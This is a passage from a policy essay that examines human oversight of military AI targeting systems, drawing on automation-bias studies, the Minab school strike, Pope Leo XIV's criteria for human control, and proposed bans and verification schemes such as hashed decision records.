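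People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The figure rose to 25% for those with some background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn concluded that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while more knowledge corrects this. Because the advice was often right, the percentages measure how much people relied on the AI rather than how often it misled them.

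### Training, distrust and the design of the screen

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and skill at the task, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%.

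The cadets also responded to evidence of reliability, changing their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" as when it was still being tested. This difference in testing had almost no effect on the civilians. West Point teaches its students about AI, and the result fits the idea that training helps. But Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove this, and the civilians had answered three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot.

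The study is good evidence that soldiers won't inevitably do what a machine tells them, but weaker evidence about how they would act in war. The cadets volunteered for a survey that took about twelve minutes, and nobody would die if they were wrong. They also had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's. An officer working through a list like Lavender's sees the machine's answer first, so he may never form his own view.

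People can also trust machines too little, a tendency that researchers call algorithm aversion. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The opposite mistake occurred in 2003, when Patriot missile batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute these accidents partly to errors in the automated identification of aircraft and partly to a practice of defaulting to the automated settings. Ordering crews to trust the machine less might have saved lives in 2003 but would have been wrong for the crew of the Vincennes.

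The West Point study probably greatly overstates how often people distrust AI advice. It reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, which would make distrust far more common than automation bias. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, about 44% of them with AI advice, would produce roughly 520 such trials in total, whether or not the AI contradicted the cadet, and the study counts 516. It therefore seems to count as distrust some trials in which a cadet was right from the start, heard the AI agree and kept the same answer.

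The layout of a screen can also improve people's judgement. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best designs make users think critically about the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can make misplaced trust more likely. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that forced people to think before accepting an AI's advice, for example by asking for their own decision first. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than ordinary explanations did, but people liked them least. An army that needs quick decisions would probably dislike them too, because they slow people down.

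### Outputs that nobody can check

Even an alert, well-trained officer needs evidence to check. Before the war in Gaza, analysts had to support a Lavender prediction with two pieces of intelligence from human sources, according to the NZ Herald. The army reduced this to one when the war began. The software raised a person's score if he was in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or if he often changed his address or phone number. Once the bombing had driven most people in Gaza from their homes, a change of address was weak evidence that someone was a militant. An officer who saw only the final score could not tell how much of it came from address changes.

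Senior commanders often knew even less. An analyst could click through to the data behind a prediction, but commanders could not tell from their reports whether a finding came from a person or an algorithm. "Everything was treated as the same," a former senior official told the Post. Commanders who didn't know when they were relying on the software could not adjust for its known weaknesses.

One unit estimated how many civilians were in about 50 buildings by comparing the number of phones connecting to a nearby tower with the number of people who normally lived in the district. If the result was 25% or less, the program showed a green light and the building went to a commander for a decision. A soldier in the unit objected that the calculation left out phones that were switched off or out of power, and children without phones. The green light did not show the commander these omissions. Human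 Rights Watch (2024) describes another tool that relied on phone locations, which the army used to follow the evacuation of northern Gaza.

According to reports cited by Woodcock and Dorsey, the Pentagon has integrated two language models, xAI's Grok and Anthropic's Claude, into Maven. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that answers in ordinary language hide the layers of computation behind them and make it hard for an operator to ask where the data came from. If an officer asks why a building is on the list, the model can give a clear, plausible explanation even when the underlying record is wrong.

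### Approval given long before the strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, American missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. Woodcock and Dorsey count at least 157 people killed, including 120 pupils, though other counts are higher. The school had once been part of a military base. A preliminary assessment by US Central Command found that intelligence maps did not show that the site had been converted to civilian use, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

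Someone had therefore classified the site years earlier, and the people who approved the strike relied on that judgement. An analyst noted in 2019 that the site contained a school, according to The Decoder's account of a Los Angeles Times report, but the note was in a system not connected to the target database. CNN found that senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Internal rules required analysts to do so every three to five years, according to a former intelligence analyst whom Woodcock and Dorsey cite.

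Officials and journalists disagree about what AI contributed. In March, officials told the New York Times that human error, not new technology, was probably the cause. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reached the same conclusion, noting that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. In September, Bloomberg reported on an unpublished Pentagon review. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), a partisan newsletter article with an overstated headline, summarises the review's findings as flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

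These accounts are compatible. People made the original error and failed to correct it, and software may then have turned the old record into a recommendation, alongside a thousand others that day. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that AI makes such errors more dangerous by removing "friction", the delays in which someone might have looked at a recent photograph. They do not show that a slower process would have saved the school, and American forces bombed the hospital in Kunduz in 2015 without any such software.

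Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This could work if the verification program uses different data. Some targeting experts have suggested an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps, The Decoder reports, which might have flagged the school for human review. A program that consulted the same old database would have repeated the mistake, and the reviewer would have seen the same wrong result from two programs.

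Autonomous weapons separate approval from killing by design. Owuamanam (2026), a Jesuit scholastic and humanitarian worker, objects that a person may authorise the weapon's deployment, but nobody "holds that death in conscience and chooses it" when the weapon kills. Someone who launches a drone to search for targets has not even named the place to be struck, as the people who approved the Minab strike did.

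### Pressure not to refuse

Even an officer with the time and evidence to reject a target may find it hard to do so. An Israeli intelligence officer quoted by Ynetnews said of his superiors that "they were always pressuring us" to provide more targets. Under a quota, someone must replace each rejected target, and the case against the next person on the list may be weaker.

The pressure can start well before a war. Under Sariel, the Israeli unit cut its Arabic specialists and removed several leaders it considered resistant to AI, according to three people quoted in the NZ Herald. Ambitious officers in such a unit would notice that resisting AI could hurt their chances of promotion. Two former senior commanders said the unit's emphasis on technology had eroded a "culture of warning" in which even junior analysts could take their concerns to the top.

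An officer who overrules the software also risks blame if the man he spared later kills soldiers. Approving is safer for him, because if the target turns out to be a family home, he and everyone above him will have followed the procedure. Nobody has measured how often fear of blame leads officers in targeting cells to approve, partly because the records don't show whether an approval was given out of fear or conviction.

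### The moral crumple zone

Sometimes the person who approved the machine's choice does get the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". The operator takes the blame for an accident, despite having had little control over it, and so protects the technology and its builders, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

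Her idea fits an accident in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while the software was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, since investigators found that she had been watching a video on her phone. But her job was to stay alert for hours in a car that nearly always drove itself correctly, and people are bad at that.

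In this problem, a person who deserves some blame gets too much of it, whereas in the responsibility gap nobody can fairly be blamed. A rule that a human must approve every strike can make excess blame more likely, because there will always be a named person who gave the approval.

In the debate over Minab, Amnesty International USA accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of shifting blame to an unnamed "human" who makes the final decisions. In October the retired general David Petraeus also said he believed a person had made the final call, EconoTimes reported. Both men may be right that a person approved the strike, but that person did not let the database go out of date, cut the staff who might have noticed, or decide how many targets to hit on the first day.

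Law professor Rebecca Crootof places the responsibility higher up in her article *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026). Kahn and colleagues argue that if officers write procedures telling soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, a soldier who does so is obeying orders rather than showing automation bias, and the fault lies with the officers.

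## Whether the Vatican criteria exclude nominal control

Leo XIV's criteria permit a gun that only shoots down missiles and forbid a drone that hunts people unattended. It is unclear whether they permit an officer to approve a software-generated list of people, although the evidence of nominal control is strongest in such cases.

The encyclical forbids leaving the decision to use lethal force to "opaque or automated processes" and requires the decision to remain under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". The four cases below resemble weapons or software that armies already use.

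### A ship's gun that fires at missiles

Many American and allied warships carry the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that fires up to 75 rounds a second at whatever its software classes as an incoming missile. It can hit a missile only in the last two kilometres or so of its approach. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers that distance in under seven seconds, so the crew switch on the automatic mode beforehand and the gun then fires on its own. When an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles in May 1987, killing 37 sailors, the ship's Phalanx was on standby and did not fire.

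The criteria permit this gun, even though it is automated, because they restrict "lethal" decisions and shooting down a missile with nobody aboard does not take a life. Jones (2020), in *Top Myths and Facts on Human Control of Autonomous Weapons*, likewise holds that a rule requiring human control would not outlaw missile defences, because their targets are not people. Paragraph 198 of the encyclical could still pose a problem for navies, because it also bars machines from taking "otherwise irreversible decisions", and destroying a missile is irreversible. Leo presumably means irreversible harm to people, but he doesn't say so.

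The gun can still endanger people. In June 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American attack aircraft that was towing a practice target. Both crew members ejected and survived, and investigators found that the ship's gunnery officer had ordered it to fire too early. So "responsible" control must include checking the sky before the gun is free to fire, which a crew usually has time to do.

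### A drone that loses its link

Suppose a pilot marks an army lorry from 500 metres away. Jamming then cuts the radio link, and the drone steers itself into the lorry 20 seconds later. On most readings the criteria permit this attack, because the pilot herself took "the decision to use lethal force" against this particular lorry after looking at it.

The word "remain" can be read in two ways. If a medic runs up to the lorry during those 20 seconds, the pilot cannot call the drone off. If Leo means that she must be able to reverse her decision until impact, he forbids the attack, but also artillery, since nobody can call back a shell. He more likely means that the decision must stay with a person, even if she can no longer steer the weapon. The Holy See's 2016 working paper was stricter and required that people be able to switch off the autonomous mode at any time. Leo does not say how long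 a drone may fly on without its link. Little changes in 20 seconds, but a drone that followed the lorry for 20 minutes might hit it outside a school the pilot never saw.

Some drones never have a link to an operator. On 6 July 2026 a group of Russian drones flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia with no operator in control, according to *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026). Their makers had trained them to find fuel canisters. One drone failed to clear a building and exploded near three people running for shelter, killing Tetiana Bubynets, 19, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the operators had "selected a target category, not a victim".

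The operators could claim they never decided to use lethal force, since they were aiming at fuel tanks. Leo's criterion about civilians is the better ground for condemning the attack, because it forbids ignoring the effect on defenceless people, and an explosion at a city petrol station is likely to affect them. Existing law may also forbid the attack, as Moffett thinks treating all fuel canisters as targets was probably a war crime.

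Leo's requirement that people be able to reconstruct decisions distinguishes the two drones more clearly. The pilot's video shows what she saw until the link failed and which lorry she marked. A drone that attacks without a link usually destroys its records when it explodes, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that nobody can then verify what it detected or targeted. Forensic analysis established that the drone in Zaporizhzhia had no link to an operator and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip, but that finding does not show how it chose its course. Leo requires all systems used in war to "guarantee" that people can retrace decisions. Read literally, this forbids such a drone unless it carries a recorder that survives the blast, which few armies would fit to a cheap drone.

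### A munition that searches for hours

A loitering munition is a drone that carries a warhead and circles until it finds a target. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, dives at radar transmitters. The Turkish Kargu-2 is a small four-rotor helicopter filled with explosives. Libyan forces used it in March 2020. The Signal's *Terminators* (2025) calls this the first known case of killer robots sent to kill people, although the UN's investigators did not establish that any of them had killed someone by itself.

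Suppose a munition flies at 100 kilometres an hour, has a camera that covers a strip 200 metres wide, and is programmed to dive at any army lorry. In six hours it can search 120 square kilometres. The officer who launched it cannot have looked at the whole area, and what he did see may have changed since.

The criteria forbid this attack. An "automated" process picks the lorry and its driver, and even if the officer made a decision at launch, it does not "remain" with him for the next six hours. The US government would reply that he had judged how, when, where and why to use the weapon. But that reply is hard to defend under Leo's wording, because the officer has not decided to kill this driver.

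Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes an attack of this kind near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine in 2024, in which a swarm of ten drones killed at least two soldiers. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the system, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". By his account, people chose the area but not which soldiers to kill.

The criteria permit the munition if it sends an operator a picture and waits for her approval before each dive, provided she has time to look. If it dives unless she stops it within ten seconds, the answer depends on what "effective" means. Leo doesn't say whether ten seconds is enough, or whether she may watch twenty munitions at once.

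### An officer with a list of names

An officer starts his shift with forty names from a decision-support system. Each name comes with a score, a phone number and the address where the man probably sleeps. If the officer approves a name, a pilot bombs the house that night.

If the reviewer sees only the score and spends 20 seconds on each name, he has in effect left the decision to the software, an opaque process, and his control is hardly "self-aware". If he instead spends an hour on each name, reads the intercepted calls, asks a colleague who knows the dialect and rejects ten of the forty, he has made the decisions himself, and his control meets Leo's description. Whether it is lawful to bomb a man in a house where his family also sleeps is a separate question.

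Many officers will fall between these extremes. An officer might spend eight minutes on each name, read the software's summary, and reject one name. The criteria do not settle this case, because they do not specify how much of a judgement an officer may adopt from software before it stops being his own.

Haste is harder to justify in this case than in the others. A missile reaches the ship in seven seconds, but an army can usually wait a day to strike a man who sleeps at the same address every night. If it hurries through a list of such men, it probably does so to approve more names. Leo rules out something close to this when he writes that speed and efficiency should never be the "supreme motivating force" behind irreversible decisions in war.

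### How the criteria could work

Leo's rule requires "self-aware" control, which depends on the person's state of mind as well as their approval. An Israeli officer told +972 Magazine that he added nothing except a stamp. That would have satisfied a rule requiring only human approval, but it would not satisfy Leo's because, by his own account, the officer lacked the required state of mind.

Medicine has a similar rule. A surgeon needs the patient's informed consent, and a signed form is not enough if nobody explained the risks. The law does not fix how long the explanation must take. In many countries, courts worked out over decades what doctors have to tell their patients. Military lawyers could work out what "self-aware" requires in the same way. A single fixed time would be crude, because ten minutes is far too long for deciding whether to intercept an incoming missile and may be too short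 for deciding whether to strike a block of flats.

Records would give the lawyers evidence of an officer's pattern of decisions, though not of what he was thinking when he approved any one name. If he approved all 600 names he was given, typically in 15 seconds each, and two of the men had died the year before, it would be hard to believe that he had thought about them. Leo wants decisions to be retraceable so that blame is not "collapsed into 'the machine'". If the records also show how many names the officer had to get through, they can keep a superior from shifting the blame onto him.

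The comparison with medicine has a weakness, however. Courts learned about bad consent because injured patients sued. A man killed in a bombed house can't sue, his relatives may never find out that software proposed him as a target, and the army keeps the records secret.

### How an army could adopt the words and change nothing

Suppose a defence ministry copies paragraph 200 of the encyclical into its targeting manual. The officer's screen now has a box beside the approval button, stating that he has considered the decision and takes responsibility for it. He ticks the box, and his commander reports that the army's control is effective, self-aware and responsible, even though the officer still approves a name every 20 seconds.

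Leo would plainly disapprove, but his text gives an outsider no way to prove the commander wrong. It sets no minimum time for each approval and no limit on how many names one officer may approve in a shift. It does not require anyone to test whether the officer understands the software. It requires the army to keep its decisions retraceable but does not specify who may see the records.

This complaint is only partly fair against an encyclical. Popes do not write detailed rules for targeting, and Leo offers his criteria "for discernment", meaning as help in forming a moral judgement. The complaint is fairer against the Holy See's November 2026 working paper, which diplomats submitted to a conference on weapons law. The paper warned about merely formal supervision, but PCh24.pl's summary of it mentions no safeguard against such supervision.

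It is also unclear whether the Holy See's position covers the list of names. Leo's October appeal, quoted by Silverman, applied to all "decisions affecting human life, freedom, and the use of force". In its 2024 statement to the GGE, the Holy See asked for human control over "the choices made by artificial intelligence programs", and proposing a man as a target is such a choice. But the moratorium and the treaty would not cover software that leaves the formal decision to a person. A Catholic officer who examines his conscience will find that the criteria apply to him, but the proposed treaty would require nothing of him.

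### A ban on weapons that target people

An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) blames the slow progress in Geneva partly on the idea of meaningful human control, because states insist on using it to separate acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones. The Holy See's position includes another way to separate them. In November it asked for a ban on LAWS that target people, which would apply regardless of how well trained the officer who launched the weapon was, and a ban on LAWS that can be expected to cause accidental casualties.

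| Case | Leo's criteria for control | The two bans proposed in November |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun firing at missiles | Permit it | Do not cover it, if the crew keep people out of its way |
| Drone that loses its link after the pilot marks a lorry | Permit it on most readings | Probably do not cover it, because the pilot chose the target |
| Munition hunting lorries for six hours | Forbid it | Cover it if attacking a lorry counts as targeting the driver, or if bystanders are likely to die |
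| Munition hunting people for six hours | Forbid it | Cover it |
| Officer approving a list of names | Give no clear answer | Do not cover him |

The drone in Zaporizhzhia shows why the Holy See needs both bans. Its targets were fuel tanks, so a ban on weapons that target people would not have covered it. The ban on weapons likely to cause accidental casualties probably would have, given where the operators sent it.

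Investigators could check what a weapon targets more easily than an officer's state of mind. The images used to train the software show what it was meant to recognise. The check has limits, because engineers with the right images can retrain software that finds lorries to find people, perhaps within days.

The ban also depends on a disputed moral premise more heavily than a control requirement does. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, finds that nearly every critique rests on the idea that killer robots are unacceptable because they are not human, and he challenges critiques built on it. If Heller is right, it is harder to explain why a machine may never target a soldier whom a person could lawfully shoot. A government could still want human control simply because a second look catches mistakes. The ban also has a practical defence, because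 a soldier can surrender or be wounded at any moment and current software may not detect it. That defence will weaken if the software improves.

Even a perfect ban on munitions that hunt people on their own would not cover the case in which software picks a person and an officer approves the attack. The ban could also push armies towards this arrangement. An army could show an operator each man's picture for two seconds and call the result a human decision.

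The GGE's definition would partly prevent this, because a weapon that can attack by itself is a LAWS even if it has an approval button. But an army could split the weapon in two. One program would find the men, and a drone with no targeting software would fly to whatever coordinates the operator approved. A lawyer would then have to ask whether the operator's two seconds amounted to a real intervention, a question the ban was supposed to make unnecessary.

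The Holy See could ask states to ban software that proposes individual people as targets, which would cover the officer's list. The objection is that armies already search phone records for suspects, and it is hard to distinguish searching from proposing. A program that sorts ten thousand phone numbers by how often each was used to call a known militant has ranked people, even if nobody calls the result a target list. Such a ban could also deprive an officer of information that helps show a man is a civilian.

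States can combine a ban with a requirement of control, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants. Since 2021, it has recommended a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Its statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026), issued during the review conference, also urged states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

### Control before the attack

Mandy Balthasar, in her article of 30 November 2026, wants oversight to cover a system's whole lifecycle. The example of the officer with the list shows why, since a decision someone made months earlier may affect more lives than any decision he makes.

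Suppose a population of 500,000 men includes 25,000 militants, and an engineer sets the score at which software adds a man to the target list. At a strict setting, the software lists 80% of the militants and 1% of the other men, or 20,000 militants and 4,750 civilians, so 19% of the list is civilians. A commander then asks for more targets, and the engineer lowers the required score. The software now lists 90% of the militants and 3% of the other men, or 22,500 militants and 14,250 civilians, so 39% of the list is civilians. The change added 2,500 militants and 9,500 civilians, but the officer sees the same screen, and each name still meets the required score.

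Leo says the people who design and authorise such a system must answer for their decisions, but he does not say that anyone has to approve a change like this one. A manual that followed Balthasar's principle could require a named commander to see how many civilians are expected to be on the list before approving the score, and to approve it again whenever someone changes it.

Some participants in the Geneva talks have asked for similar duties. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports on a January 2026 meeting between the GGE's chair and observers, who included states outside the treaty, international organisations and campaigners. A few wanted the draft to require legal reviews, testing and training, which it only recommended. Others pointed out that developers update AI systems continuously, and wanted users retrained after modifications.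 One delegation encouraged oversight of development and supply chains. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, also combine human control with design limits and oversight throughout a system's life.

A defender would object that if Ukrainian engineers change a drone's software every week to get round Russian jamming, a legal review of each version could leave soldiers with last month's software. A treaty could limit full reviews to significant changes, but someone would have to decide which changes are significant. Acheson reports unease about the same word in the draft, which barred a machine only from "significantly" modifying its mission's parameters without human intervention. An automatic test would catch some dangerous updates. Engineers could run each new version overnight on the same few thousand images of ambulances,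 buses and tanks, and request a legal review if it made more mistakes than the last one. The test would not show how the new version handled anything missing from those images.

A treaty would also need a rule that control at one stage cannot make up for its absence at another. Otherwise, governments could offer careful design in place of control during the attack.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz would put more of the burden on states and companies, because criminal law requires a person who intended a particular attack, and there may not be one. He wants enforceable obligations for states that field unpredictable weapons and liability for the companies that build them. Liability would give a company a reason to warn an army about weaknesses in the software it sells. Armies may not want this liability, since a company that fears lawsuits will charge more or refuse to sell to them. In the United States,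 a 1988 Supreme Court ruling already shields military suppliers from most claims over the design of equipment they build to government-approved specifications.

### Checking the officer

A military manual could also set a minimum review time for each kind of target, limit how many names an officer may approve in a shift, and require him to write down his own view of the evidence before he sees the software's score. It could forbid quotas and protect officers who refuse. The likely objection is that officers will leave a file open until the minimum time has passed without reviewing it.

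The manual would therefore have to require a test of judgement as well as time. Airports test their screeners with software that inserts pictures of guns into the X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices. An army could similarly add invented men to the officer's list, with evidence that a careful reader would reject.

The test needs many planted names to provide good evidence. An officer who catches only 90% of wrong names has a little under a 5% chance (0.9^29) of catching 29 planted ones in a row, so catching all 29 is fairly good evidence that an officer's true rate is above 90%. If one name in fifty is planted, he has to review 1,450 names to see 29 planted ones. At eight minutes each, that takes 193 hours, or about five working weeks. An army could get an answer sooner by pooling the results of a whole unit, though the average might hide one officer who approves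 everything.

Planting invented names in a live list is also risky. Someone has to remove the approved ones before they reach a pilot, and a mistake could send him to bomb a real house at the man's supposed address. Training exercises are safer, but officers who know they are in one will read more carefully than they do on an ordinary night.

An outsider would still have to take the army's word for the results. Gubrud (2015) lists the usual objections to banning a new weapon in advance: it is "indefinable", "unverifiable", and everybody already has it. In 2013 he and the German physicist Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to check human control without making armies publish their secrets. For each attack, the army would store a record of what the operator saw and ordered. It would calculate a short code, called a hash, from the record and give only the hash to an international body. Changing even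 one character of the record would produce a different hash. If someone later disputed the attack, the army would open the record, and inspectors would recalculate the hash to see whether it matched.

The same method would work for the list of names. If a scandal broke, it would show that nobody had since altered the record, including the entries for how long the officer looked and what evidence he opened. It would not show that the record was true when it was made, and it could not stop an army from refusing to open it. A treaty might address such a refusal by letting inspectors treat it as evidence against the army. Governments would also worry that the number of codes revealed how many attacks they were launching, but they could hide this by also sending in codes for empty records.

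Leo does not mention inspection in his criteria for weapons, but in paragraph 218 he counts "verifiable guarantees" among the means of making peace, so a Catholic government could support such a scheme without going beyond the encyclical. It could also act without waiting for a treaty. Albert's proposal that Congress withhold money from military AI programmes that break the law could extend to a targeting unit whose officers keep approving invented men as targets. Congress would then depend on tests that the army had designed and marked itself, unless it also paid someone outside the army to run them.
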